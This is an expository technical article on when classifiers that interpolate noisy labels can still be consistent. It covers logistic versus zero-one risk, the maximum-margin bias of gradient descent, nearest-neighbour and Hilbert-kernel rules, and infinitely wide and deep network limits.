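# Consistency of Interpolating Classifiers under Logistic Loss

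## The question and the two kinds of risk

A binary classifier assigns one of two labels to each input. An algorithm builds it from labeled training examples, and usually some of those labels are wrong. A classifier *interpolates* its training data when it predicts the recorded label for every training example, including the mislabeled ones. In statistics, a method is *consistent* if, as the number of training examples grows, its error rate approaches the lowest rate any rule can reach.

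For a long time most statisticians assumed that the two properties exclude each other. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, cite a standard book on nonparametric statistics that rejects one procedure as "not a reasonable estimate" because it can interpolate the data. Engineers, however, routinely train neural networks until they fit every training label, and these networks often predict well on new data even when many of the labels were wrong.

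The training algorithm minimises a smooth substitute for the error rate, most often the logistic loss, which depends on how confident a prediction was as well as on whether it was right. There are therefore two measures of success on new data, the error rate and the expected logistic loss. A classifier can reach the best possible error rate while its expected logistic loss grows without limit.

### Noisy labels and the Bayes classifier

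Let X be a random input and Y its label, either +1 or −1. The conditional label probability η(x) is the probability that Y = +1 given X = x. Labels are noisy when η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1 for a non-negligible share of inputs. The simplest noise model flips each clean label with a fixed probability p below one half, called the flip rate. Then η(x) is 1 − p when the clean label is +1 and p when it is −1.

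The classifiers considered here take the sign of a real-valued score f(x). The zero-one risk of f is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh example:

R(f) = P(Y ≠ sign f(X)).

At an input x, the prediction +1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and the prediction −1 is wrong with probability η(x). The *Bayes classifier* predicts the more likely label at every input. Its error rate is the *Bayes risk*, R∗ = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))], and no classifier has a lower one. If the flip rate is a constant p, the Bayes risk is p.

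How much worse is some other rule f? Where f agrees with the Bayes classifier, the two err equally often. Where it disagrees, f errs with the larger of the probabilities η(x) and 1 − η(x) in place of the smaller, and the difference between them is |2η(x) − 1|. Averaging over inputs gives the excess zero-one risk:

R(f) − R∗ = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · 1{f disagrees with the Bayes classifier at X} ].

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, credit this identity to a textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, and most proofs in the area start from it. Disagreeing with the Bayes classifier adds no excess risk where both labels are equally likely, and adds the most where the label is nearly certain. With a flip rate of 0.2, the factor |2η − 1| is 0.6 everywhere, so a rule that disagrees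 with the Bayes classifier on a tenth of inputs has excess risk 0.06 and zero-one risk 0.26.

Some authors measure a classifier's error against clean test labels and others against noisy ones. By the same arithmetic, an error rate e on clean labels corresponds to p + (1 − 2p)e on noisy labels, so the clean error tends to zero exactly when the noisy error tends to the Bayes risk.

### What consistency requires

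A learning rule turns a random sample of n examples into a score fₙ, so R(fₙ) is random too. The rule is *weakly consistent* for a distribution if the average of R(fₙ) over samples tends to R∗. Since excess risk lies between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to convergence in probability. The rule is *strongly consistent* if R(fₙ) tends to R∗ with probability one as a single sample keeps growing, and strong consistency implies weak. *Universal* consistency means the convergence holds for every distribution of (X, Y). Steinwart (2005), in *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers*, describes universally consistent classifiers as able to learn asymptotically "in every classification task". The methods in that paper explicitly penalize complexity, which a rule trained simply to fit its data does not do.

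In these definitions, the distribution is fixed as n grows. Many theorems about interpolation instead concern a sequence of distributions, one for each n, in which the input dimension or signal strength increases with n. They establish that the excess risk tends to zero along that sequence, but this may not establish what happens as more data is collected from one fixed distribution.

The two readings can diverge widely, as an example from Belkin and colleagues shows. They analyse a rule that divides space into simplices with training points as corners and interpolates linearly inside each. In any fixed dimension d, the rule's excess risk generally levels off above zero. This limit shrinks as d increases, at a rate of order 2⁻ᵈ under favourable conditions. If d grows slowly enough with n, the excess risk therefore tends to zero, even though the rule is not consistent at any fixed d.

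Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, point out that much of the positive theory requires the dimension to be at least comparable to the sample size, and argue that the realistic limit keeps the dimension fixed as the sample grows. An intermediate possibility is an input with infinitely many coordinates, which can have one fixed distribution and still allow any finite sample to be fitted. For linear regression, however, they note that the overfitting is then harmless only if the variances of the coordinates decay at a particular slow rate.

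Mallinar and colleagues also supply names for the possible outcomes. Applied to an interpolating rule with two classes, they are:

- *Benign* overfitting: the zero-one risk tends to the Bayes risk, so the rule interpolates and is consistent.
- *Tempered* overfitting: the risk tends to a value strictly between the Bayes risk and one half.
- *Catastrophic* overfitting: the risk tends to one half, the error rate of a random guess.

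A limit might also fail to exist, though Mallinar and colleagues know of no reasonable algorithm for which this happens. In their experiments, fully trained neural networks fell in the middle category, tempered. This category is useful because "inconsistent" describes both a rule that settles at 21 per cent error when the optimum is 20 and a rule that does no better than a coin toss.

### The logistic loss as an estimate of probability

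Minimising the number of training errors is computationally intractable for most useful families of classifiers. The usual remedy is to minimise a *surrogate loss* instead, a continuous function that is easier to work with. The logistic loss of a score f(x) on an example with label y is ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))). It is small when the score is large and has the right sign, equals ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when the score is zero, and grows roughly in proportion to the size of the score when the sign is wrong. The *logistic risk* L(f) is the expected logistic loss of f on a fresh example.

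To find the best score, fix an input, write η for η(x) and let s be the score there. The expected loss is

C(s) = η ln(1 + exp(−s)) + (1 − η) ln(1 + exp(s)).

Now let q = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). This is the probability of a positive label that the score s implies, and it rises from 0 to 1 as s runs from −∞ to +∞. The derivative of C with respect to s works out to q − η. It is negative while the implied probability is too low and positive once it is too high, so the minimum lies at q = η, which means

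s = ln(η/(1 − η)).

This score is positive exactly when η exceeds one half. Minimising the logistic risk over all functions therefore gives both the Bayes classifier and the conditional probabilities. Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2024), in *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss*, stress that classification requires only the sign of 2η − 1. They also stress the difficulty that the best score is unbounded when η comes close to 0 or 1, and infinite when the labels have no noise.

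The cost of using a different score has a standard form. Since 1 + exp(−s) = 1/q and 1 + exp(s) = 1/(1 − q), the expected loss is −η ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q). At the best score q equals η. Subtracting the minimum leaves

η ln(η/q) + (1 − η) ln((1 − η)/(1 − q)),

which is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(η‖q), a measure of how far a coin with bias q is from a coin with bias η. It is zero only if q = η. Averaged over inputs, with q(x) now standing for the probability implied by f(x), this gives

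L(f) − L∗ = E[ KL(η(X) ‖ q(X)) ],

where L∗ is the smallest possible logistic risk. The excess logistic risk therefore measures how badly a score estimates probabilities, and the location of the decision boundary enters only through that.

### From logistic risk to zero-one risk

A good probability estimate makes a good classifier, and a short calculation quantifies this. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives the calculation for Gaussian inputs, but it holds for any distribution of X.

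1. Start from the identity for the excess zero-one risk, R(f) − R∗ = E[ |2η − 1| · 1{disagreement} ].
2. Where f disagrees with the Bayes classifier, q and η lie on opposite sides of one half (or q equals one half). The distance from η to one half is then no greater than the distance from η to q, so |2η − 1| ≤ 2|η − q|.
3. Substitute this bound and drop the indicator, which can only increase the right-hand side. The excess zero-one risk is at most 2E|η − q|.
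4. By Jensen's inequality the mean of |η − q| is at most the square root of the mean of (η − q)². The bound becomes 2√E[(η − q)²].
5. Pinsker's inequality, for two coins, states that KL(η‖q) ≥ 2(η − q)². Replace (η − q)² by half the divergence.

The result is the comparison inequality for the logistic loss:

R(f) − R∗ ≤ √( 2 (L(f) − L∗) ).

Pinsker's inequality follows from Taylor's theorem in this case. The second derivative of η ln η + (1 − η) ln(1 − η) is 1/(η(1 − η)), which is at least 4, so KL(η‖q) ≥ 2(η − q)².

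The quantity in step 4, E[(η − q)²], is the *calibration error* that Wu and colleagues use. They call a predictor calibrated if this error tends to zero. The proof thus shows that logistic consistency (convergence of L(f) to L∗) implies calibration, which in turn implies zero-one consistency.

Because of the square root, the inequality guarantees an excess error rate below one percentage point only when the excess logistic risk is below 0.00005. The guarantee is stronger when labels are less ambiguous. For example, if η is 0.8 or 0.2 everywhere, the expected logistic loss at any input where f has the wrong sign is at least ln 2, while the optimum is about 0.500. Each unit of probability on such inputs therefore adds at least 0.193 to the excess logistic risk and exactly 0.6 to the excess zero-one risk. The excess zero-one risk is then at most about 3.1 times the excess logistic risk, with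 no square root.

The general theory behind such bounds comes from two papers. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, proved a comparison inequality for a broad family of convex losses. The proof uses a lower bound, at each value of η, on how far the expected loss at the uninformative score of zero exceeds its minimum. For the logistic loss this excess is at least 2(η − ½)², which gives the constant √2 above. Bartlett and colleagues then found the best possible bound for any nonnegative loss. They call a loss *classification-calibrated* if, whenever η differs from one half, forcing the score to have the wrong sign strictly increases the minimum expected loss. This is the weakest condition under which driving the surrogate risk to its minimum guarantees consistency for every distribution. A convex loss satisfies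 it exactly when the loss is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there, and the logistic loss has slope −½ at zero.

### The converse fails

A small zero-one risk does not guarantee a small logistic risk. If η(x) = 0.8 for every input, the Bayes classifier always predicts +1 and the Bayes risk is 0.2. Any constant score s > 0 gives the same predictions, but its logistic risk is 0.8 ln(1 + exp(−s)) + 0.2 ln(1 + exp(s)), which depends heavily on s.

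| Constant score s | Implied probability of +1 | Zero-one risk | Logistic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.2 | 20 |

All four rules are optimal classifiers, but only the one in the second row gives the right probability. Further down, the fifth of examples with negative labels each incur a loss of about s, so the logistic risk grows like 0.2s without bound. The calibration error stays bounded because probabilities cannot exceed 1, and it tends to (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.

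When gradient descent can fit the data, the scores keep growing while the predictions settle down. The example is therefore relevant to practice, even though nobody would choose a constant score of 100.

### Where gradient descent goes

The linear score f(x) = w·x has a weight vector w, which gradient descent adjusts in small steps to reduce the average logistic loss on the training set. The training set is *linearly separable* if some vector u gives every example a score of the correct sign, that is, yᵢ u·xᵢ > 0 for all i. A training set with noisy labels can still be separable. Wu and colleagues observe that if the n training inputs are linearly independent, the equations w·xᵢ = yᵢ have a solution whatever the labels are. Training sets with at least as many dimensions as examples are therefore usually separable.

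On separable data the training loss has no minimum, because scaling u up brings every term of the loss closer to zero without reaching it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that the norm of w therefore grows without bound under gradient descent. The inner product of u with the gradient is a sum of strictly negative terms, so the gradient is never zero at a finite w. But gradient descent on a smooth function, with a suitable step size, drives the gradient to zero, which is impossible here if w stays bounded.

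The direction of w still converges. Once example i has a large score, its contribution to each update is roughly proportional to exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ). Suppose w has norm 20 and two examples lie at distances 0.5 and 1 from the decision boundary. Their scores are 10 and 20, so the nearer one has about 22,000 times the influence of the other. As the norm grows, the direction comes to depend almost entirely on the examples nearest the boundary, the *support vectors*. The limit is then a combination of support vectors with nonnegative weights, which is the optimality condition for finding the shortest w that satisfies yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. Rescaled to unit norm, the solution is the *maximum-margin classifier*, the unit-norm separating rule with the largest minimum signed score on the training set.

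Soudry and colleagues prove that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the solution of that shortest-vector problem. The remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows at most like ln ln t for the exceptions. The logarithm has a simple origin: the score of the nearest examples, call it m, rises at each step by an amount proportional to exp(−m), and a quantity that grows in this way grows like ln t. The training loss falls as 1/t, but the error in direction falls only as 1/ln t. At that rate, halving the error means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million.

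Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, independently proved the convergence in direction and also dealt with data that are only partly separable. For such data, the iterates approach a ray that starts at the finite optimum on the non-separable part and points in the maximum-margin direction of the largest separable part.

This tendency to reach one solution among the many that fit the data is called an *implicit bias* because the loss has no term for the margin. It depends on both the algorithm and the loss. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to every constant step size, including steps so large that the loss oscillates as it falls. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that using a loss with a sufficiently heavy tail leads to a different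 solution, and in an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, the optimiser ADAM separated the data without approaching the maximum margin. In linear regression, by contrast, the interpolating solutions are finite, and the counterpart of the maximum-margin direction is the solution of smallest norm (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

The consequence for fresh data is severe. When a score is scaled up by a large factor c, its logistic loss approaches c times the amount by which the original score fell on the wrong side of zero, and zero if it was on the right side. The logistic risk of w(t) is therefore about

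ln t · E[ max(0, −Y ŵ·X) ].

With noisy labels, every direction misclassifies some fresh examples, so the expectation is positive and the logistic risk tends to infinity for a fixed training set of any size. Wu and colleagues prove this for Gaussian inputs with labels from a logistic model, and show that the calibration error stays above a positive constant. As a remedy, they study *early stopping*, which ends training before the model fits all the labels.

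A milder form of the effect appears in ordinary practice, because a few misclassified test examples are enough to cause it. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images for 4,000 passes through the data. From pass 50 to pass 4,000, the loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the error rate on them fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. Someone who used only the loss to decide when to stop training would have stopped far too early to reach the lower error rate.

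Gradient descent run to its limit on noisy, separable data therefore cannot achieve logistic consistency. Zero-one consistency remains possible, because the zero-one risk depends only on the direction of w. But the comparison inequality cannot be used to prove it, because its right-hand side is infinite. A proof must instead use the geometry of the maximum-margin direction or some other property of the trained rule.

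### Interpolation alone is easy

The existence alone of a consistent interpolating classifier is easy to prove when the distribution of inputs has no atoms, meaning that no single point has positive probability. Let gₙ be any consistent rule, such as a vote among the k nearest training points with k growing at a suitable rate. Let a new rule return the recorded label Yᵢ at each training input Xᵢ and agree with gₙ everywhere else. The training inputs are distinct with probability one, so their labels cannot conflict and the new rule interpolates. A fresh input coincides with a training input with probability zero, so the new rule has the same risk as gₙ and is also consistent.

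The same construction works for the logistic risk. If we replace a calibrated score's values at the training points with large values of the correct sign, the training loss becomes arbitrarily small while L(f) stays the same. Interpolation alone therefore does not make the logistic risk diverge. The risk diverges under gradient descent because a linear score cannot become large at the training points and stay moderate everywhere else.

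The condition on atoms matters because if an input has positive probability and a noisy label, a large enough sample will contain it with both labels, and no function can match both. Anyone claiming universal consistency for interpolating rules therefore has to exclude such distributions or specify what the rule does with conflicting labels.

Overwriting also produces very bad interpolators. Overwriting the rule that always contradicts the Bayes classifier gives a classifier that fits the training labels perfectly but has a zero-one risk of 1 − R∗. With a flip rate of 0.2, interpolators of the same sample range in risk from 0.2 to 0.8, and one cannot tell from the perfect fit where in that range a given interpolator lies. The interesting question is about rules obtained by training in practice, such as linear classifiers, kernel methods and neural networks, where a wrong label at one point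 affects predictions at nearby points.

### Why uniform convergence cannot give the proof

The usual proof that a trained classifier generalises compares training error with true error over a whole class of functions at once. Let R̂(f) be the fraction of training examples that f misclassifies, and suppose that |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ εₙ for every f in the class, with εₙ tending to zero. This is *uniform convergence*. If f̂ has the smallest training error in the class and f° the smallest true error, then

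R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + εₙ ≤ R̂(f°) + εₙ ≤ R(f°) + 2εₙ,

and f̂ is nearly as good as the best member. Bartlett and colleagues use the same three steps for surrogate losses.

Now suppose a member of the class interpolates noisy labels. Its training error is zero, so uniform convergence puts its true error at no more than εₙ. But no rule has a true error below the Bayes risk R∗, which is positive. These two bounds contradict each other once n is large enough that εₙ < R∗. So a class rich enough to interpolate noisy data at large n does not have uniform convergence.

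Choosing a smaller class does not avoid this problem, because even if the class contains only the classifier that the algorithm returned, the gap between its training error and its true error is at least R∗, which is 0.2 at every sample size in the running example. Belkin and colleagues made this point against standard capacity measures, such as the VC dimension, and against arguments from *stability*, which limit how much the output can change when a few training examples change. The objection would not apply to a bound on the gap that converges to exactly R∗, but in 2018 they considered it an open question whether any capacity-based bound does this.

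For the logistic loss, the obstruction takes effect a little later, once the training loss falls below L∗, the smallest achievable logistic risk. A classifier can interpolate with scores that have the right sign but are close to zero, and its training loss is then close to ln 2, which creates no conflict. Gradient descent on separable data always gets below L∗, because its training loss tends to zero.

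A proof that an interpolating rule is consistent must therefore use some property of the particular interpolator that the algorithm selects. That property is the maximum margin for gradient descent on a linear model, and locality for rules that predict from nearby training points. Analyses of these local rules calculate the true risk directly from how the labels around a new input combine, and Belkin and colleagues note that such analyses never compare training error with true error.

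## Nearest-neighbour and singular-kernel rules

The clearest positive results concern rules that predict from nearby training points. These rules fit every training label by construction, without minimising a training loss. The results below assume that the inputs have a density, so no two training inputs coincide.

### One neighbour

The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training input. A training input is its own closest point, so the rule interpolates.

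To find its limiting risk, fix x and let n grow. The distance from x to the nearest training input X′ tends to zero. If η is continuous at x, then η(X′) tends to η(x). In the limit, the label at X′ and the fresh label at x are two independent tosses of the same coin, which lands positive with probability η(x). The rule errs when the two tosses differ, which happens with probability η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η. Averaged over inputs, the limiting risk is

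E[ 2η(X)(1 − η(X)) ].

If η is 0.8 everywhere, the asymptotic risk of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The Bayes risk is 0.2, so the excess risk is 0.12.

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart bounded the limiting risk in 1967. If r is the smaller of η and 1 − η, the limiting risk is E[2r(1 − r)]. Because r(1 − r) is concave, Jensen's inequality bounds this by 2R∗(1 − R∗), which is at most twice the Bayes risk R∗. At a flip rate of one per cent, the limiting risk is 0.0198. This is tempered overfitting, and it persists with more data because each prediction still depends on a single noisy label.

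Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compared five learners that each fitted 4,096 noisy examples with a training error of 0.001. The one-nearest-neighbour rule had an excess risk of 0.125, while a lookup table laid over a smoothed vote (the overwriting construction) had 0.001. The flip rate was 0.2 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the other half, so the formula above gives a limiting excess risk of 0.10 for the nearest-neighbour rule. The remaining 0.025 probably comes from 16 irrelevant binary features, which affect the choice of neighbour at this sample size.

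### A fixed number of labels

Averaging over more labels reduces the noise. An ordinary vote among k neighbours does this, but it stops interpolating once k exceeds one. The simplicial rule of Belkin, Hsu and Mitra takes a weighted average of the d + 1 labels at the corners of the simplex containing x. It still interpolates because, when x is at a corner, that corner's label gets all the weight.

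Their theorem assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over a polytope, that η is smooth, and that the simplices come from a Delaunay triangulation, so they shrink as the sample fills the space. This shrinking removes the bias, leaving only label noise. At a uniformly random point in a simplex, the squares of the d + 1 corner weights sum to 2/(d + 2) on average. In the limit, the mean squared error of the estimated probability is therefore at most 2/(d + 2) times the noise variance E[η(1 − η)].

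The resulting bound on classification error is weak. With η = 0.8 in ten dimensions, it allows an excess risk of 0.33, more than the nearest-neighbour rule actually has. Considering one simplex is more informative. Suppose one corner is wrongly labelled and the others are correct. The simplicial rule errs only where the wrong corner's weight exceeds one half, which is a half-size copy of the simplex with 2⁻ᵈ of its volume. The nearest-neighbour rule errs on about 1/d of the volume. In ten dimensions these fractions are about 0.1 and 10 per cent. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra prove the exponential decay in d mentioned earlier, assuming that η stays a fixed distance from one half and is Lipschitz away from a well-behaved class boundary.

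### The Hilbert kernel estimate

Consistency in a fixed dimension requires the number of labels that influence a prediction to grow with n, and interpolation requires each label to override all the others at its own training input. A weight that becomes infinite at distance zero can satisfy both requirements.

Let Zᵢ be 1 if the i-th training label is positive and 0 if it is negative. A *Nadaraya–Watson estimate* is a weighted average of labels,

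η̂(x) = Σ K(x − Xᵢ) Zᵢ / Σ K(x − Xᵢ),

where the function K, called the *kernel*, turns a displacement into a weight. The classifier predicts +1 where η̂ exceeds one half. Devroye, Györfi and Krzyzak (1998), in *The Hilbert Kernel Regression Estimate*, studied the kernel K(u) = 1/‖u‖ᵈ, where d is the dimension of the input. It has no bandwidth to tune, since a change in the unit of distance multiplies every weight by the same factor. As x approaches Xᵢ, the i-th weight goes to infinity while the others stay finite, and η̂(x) tends to Zᵢ.

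At a typical input x the weights are far more even. About nρVr^d training points lie within a small distance r of x, where ρ is the density at x and V is the volume of the unit ball. The i-th nearest point is therefore at a distance r with r^d ≈ i/(nρV), and its weight is about nρV/i. Relative to the nearest point, the neighbours have weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to roughly ln n. With a million examples the total is 14.4, so the nearest point has about 7 per cent of the weight and the ten nearest have about 20 per cent. The share of any fixed number of neighbours falls like 1/ln n, as does the share of all points beyond any fixed distance. As n grows, most of the weight therefore lies on points that become both closer to x, which removes the bias, and more numerous, which averages out the noise.

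Devroye and colleagues proved that the estimate converges weakly to the regression function (here η) whenever X has a density and Y is bounded. Labels are always bounded, so the classifier is weakly consistent whenever the inputs have a density. This is nearly universal consistency, but it excludes inputs with atoms, an exception no interpolating rule can avoid, and some other cases, such as inputs confined to a surface.

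They also proved that strong convergence fails. Mitra and Sire give a heuristic reason in *Parameter-free Statistically Consistent Interpolation*. The chance that a given one of n examples has more than a fraction ε of the weight at x is about (1 − ε)/(ε n ln n). The sum of 1/(n ln n) over all n diverges, though only as fast as ln ln n. As the sample grows, new examples therefore keep landing close enough to x to determine the prediction there, and some of them have wrong labels. This failure is at a fixed input, so it does not by itself settle whether the zero-one risk, an average over inputs, converges with probability one.

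Convergence is very slow. Mitra and Sire prove that where the density is positive and continuous and η is continuous, the expected squared error of η̂(x) is asymptotically η(1 − η)/ln n in every dimension. With η = 0.8 and a million examples, the typical error in the estimated probability is about 0.11. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 6 × 10²⁷ examples. Their general bound on the excess zero-one risk, 2√(η(1 − η)/ln n), is still 0.22 for a million examples.

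Because the squared error tends to zero, η̂ is a calibrated predictor that interpolates noisy labels. With the score f(x) = ln(η̂/(1 − η̂)), the rule also appears to be logistically consistent when η stays away from 0 and 1, though the argument is a heuristic estimate, not a theorem. The score is infinite at the training inputs, but those have probability zero. By the heuristic formula above, the chance that some example has all but a small fraction δ of the weight at a random input is about δ/ln n. Scores as large as ln(1/δ) are correspondingly rare, and together they add only about 1/ln n to the logistic risk. The one-nearest-neighbour rule, by contrast, estimates every probability as 0 or 1, so its logistic risk is infinite if the labels are noisy.

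### Exponents other than the dimension

The exponent d is special because it gives the i-th neighbour a relative weight of 1/i. With a general exponent a, the relative weight is i^(−a/d). If a is greater than d, these weights have a finite sum, so the first few neighbours dominate however large n is. If a is less than d, the sum grows like a power of n and most of the weight belongs to distant points.

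In *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) work out the consequences when labels are flipped with probability p and the clean label is constant near almost every input.

For a > d, a fixed number k of neighbours determines the prediction with high probability. The rule is right if none of the k labels is flipped, so its error on clean labels is at most about kp. It is wrong if all k are flipped, so the error is at least about pᵏ. A careful version of this argument gives an upper bound of order p, up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound that is a power of p. The lower bound holds for every target covered by the analysis. Overfitting in this range is therefore tempered, and it is mild when few labels are wrong.

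For a < d, Barzilai and colleagues construct a distribution on which the rule fails. A small ball with probability c has clean label −1, and a surrounding shell has clean label +1. At an input inside the ball, the examples in the shell contribute order n to the weighted vote. The examples in the ball contribute only about cn/(1 − a/d), up to a constant, because the kernel is integrable at zero when a < d. If c is small enough, the shell outweighs the ball and the rule misclassifies the whole ball, even when almost no labels are wrong. Barzilai and colleagues call this catastrophic because the error does not shrink with p. Mallinar and colleagues require an error rate of one half for catastrophic overfitting, so under their definition it would count as tempered.

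Their simulations show the same asymmetry. For data on a line, with 2,000 examples and a tenth of the probability on negative inputs, the error quickly reached 0.1 as the exponent fell below 1, so the rule misclassified every negative input. As the exponent rose above 1, the error increased gradually, by an amount that depended on the flip rate. For data on the surface of a sphere in three-dimensional space, the best exponent was 2, the dimension of the surface. If that dimension is unknown, guessing too high is safer than guessing too low.

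### Local averaging and the optimal rate

An exponent below d does not prevent consistency if the rule ignores distant points. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra use only the k nearest neighbours, with weights proportional to the distance to the power −a, where 0 < a < d/2. They assume that the inputs are uniform on a compact region without thin spikes and that |η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ A‖x − x′‖^α. With k of order n^(2α/(2α+d)), the expected squared error falls like n^(−2α/(2α+d)). This rate is *minimax*, meaning that no estimator has a faster worst-case rate over functions of this smoothness. The excess zero-one risk falls at least as fast as the square root of this rate, n^(−α/(2α+d)). If η is also seldom close to one half, in the sense that the probability that |η − ½| ≤ t is at most a constant multiple of t^γ, the chance of disagreeing with the Bayes classifier falls like n^(−αγ/(α(2+γ)+d)).

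An earlier draft of Belkin, Hsu and Mitra's paper had a slower rate. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018) first obtained the optimal rate in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, and Belkin, Hsu and Mitra then sharpened their own analysis. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov's rule uses every example within distance h of x instead of a fixed number of neighbours. Its kernel is K(u) = ‖u‖^(−a) for ‖u‖ ≤ 1 and zero otherwise, applied to u = (x − Xᵢ)/h, again with 0 < a < d/2. They assume that the density lies between two positive constants on its support, and that small balls around points of the support have probability at least a constant times hᵈ. The proof is short for α up to 1. Below, C stands for constants that do not depend on n or h, and wᵢ for the normalised weight of example i.

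1. *Empty neighbourhoods.* The chance that no example lies within h of x is at most exp(−Cnhᵈ). The squared error is then at most 1, so this case adds a negligible amount.

2. *Decomposition.* Otherwise the error splits into two sums,

 η̂(x) − η(x) = Σ wᵢ (η(Xᵢ) − η(x)) + Σ wᵢ (Zᵢ − η(Xᵢ)).

Given the inputs, the terms Zᵢ − η(Xᵢ) are independent with mean zero, so the expected squared error is the expected square of the first sum (the bias) plus the expected square of the second (the variance).

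3. *Bias.* Every example with positive weight lies within h of x, so each difference η(Xᵢ) − η(x) is at most Ah^α in size. A weighted average of these differences is no larger, however uneven the weights. The squared bias is at most A²h^(2α).

4. *Variance.* Each label has variance at most 1/4, so the variance is at most a quarter of E[Σ wᵢ²]. By symmetry, this expectation is n times the mean of K₁²/(ΣKᵢ)², where Kᵢ is the unnormalised weight.
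 - Inside the ball each Kᵢ is at least 1, so the denominator is at least the square of the number of examples there. By Bernstein's inequality that number is at least Cnhᵈ, except with probability exp(−Cnhᵈ). In the exceptional case Σ wᵢ² is still at most 1.
 - For the numerator, a change to polar coordinates shows that the mean of K₁² is at most Chᵈ times the integral of r^(d−1−2a) from 0 to 1. This integral is 1/(d − 2a), and it is finite exactly when a < d/2.

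 Together, these bounds give a variance of at most n · Chᵈ/(nhᵈ)² = C/(nhᵈ), plus an exponentially small term.

5. *Balance.* The total is of order h^(2α) + 1/(nhᵈ). The two terms are equal when h = n^(−1/(2α+d)), and each is then n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

Interpolation increases the error bound by only a constant factor here. The spike in K is narrow enough that it raises the variance only by a factor related to 1/(d − 2a) and leaves the bias bound unchanged. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov extend the result to α up to 2 if the density is also smooth.

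These rates get worse as the dimension grows, as any estimator's must under the same assumptions. With α = 1 and a million examples, the factor n^(−2/(2+d)) is 0.001 in two dimensions and 0.28 in twenty.

### Small regions around wrong labels

A consistent interpolating classifier still reproduces every wrong training label, so it disagrees with the Bayes classifier at every mislabeled training input. For rules such as these, it also disagrees on a small region around each of those inputs. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra show that these points of disagreement come close to every input as the sample grows, assuming a compact domain with a positive density and label noise everywhere. Finitely many balls of radius ε cover the domain. If the sample size n is large enough, every ball very probably contains a mislabeled training input, so every point is within 2ε of one.

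Consistency requires only that the total probability of the regions of disagreement tends to zero, at least where η differs from one half. A rough calculation shows how this happens for the Hilbert kernel. Mitra and Sire prove that an example at a small distance r from x has an expected share of the weight close to 1/(1 + ρVr^d n ln n). With η = 0.8, a wrong label reverses the prediction once its share exceeds 3/8, because the remaining weight then contributes less than 0.5 to η̂. Solving for r gives each wrong label a region with probability 5/(3n ln n). There are about 0.2n wrong labels, so the regions have a total probability of 1/(3 ln n), which is 2.4 per cent at a million examples. Under the one-nearest-neighbour rule each region has an average probability of 1/n, so the total stays at 0.2. The extra factor of ln n therefore makes overfitting benign for the Hilbert kernel, rather than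 tempered as it is for the one-nearest-neighbour rule.

The estimated probability therefore cannot converge *uniformly*, meaning with its largest error over all inputs tending to zero. At a mislabeled example with η = 0.8, the estimate is 0 and the error is 0.8 at every sample size. The mean squared error can still tend to zero, because it gives each region a weight equal to its probability. (The uniform convergence ruled out earlier, of training error to true error over a class of functions, is a different property.)

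Belkin, Hsu and Mitra propose these regions as an explanation of *adversarial examples*, inputs that a network misclassifies after a tiny, deliberately chosen change. This would fit the observation that random changes seldom produce such inputs, while a targeted search finds them easily. However, the theorem supports this explanation only in low dimensions. For every input to have a wrong label nearby, the sample must be at least as large as the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the domain. That number grows like ε⁻ᵈ, and no image dataset is close to that size.

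### Infinitely wide and deep networks

Singular kernels also arise from an idealised kind of neural network. As a network's width tends to infinity, with suitable random initialisation, gradient descent on the squared loss gives the same predictor as regression with a fixed kernel, the *neural tangent kernel*. The kernel's value at two inputs is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights at those inputs. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, also let the depth tend to infinity, with the sample size fixed. Their classifier is the sign of the kernel-regression solution, so their result is for training with the squared loss, not the logistic loss.

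The limit depends on the *activation function* φ, the nonlinear function applied at each unit. Let z be a standard normal variable.

| Mean of φ(z) | Mean of φ′(z) | Limiting classifier | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not zero | Any | Majority vote over the whole training set | No |
| Zero | Zero | One nearest neighbour | No |
| Zero | Not zero | Singular-kernel rule | If the exponent equals d |

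The first row includes the ReLU activation, max(z, 0), whose infinitely deep limit predicts the more common training label at every new input. Radhakrishnan and colleagues settle this row's borderline case, where the mean of φ′(z)² is exactly 1, only for the activations studied so far. One example in the second row is φ(x) = (x² − 1)/√2.

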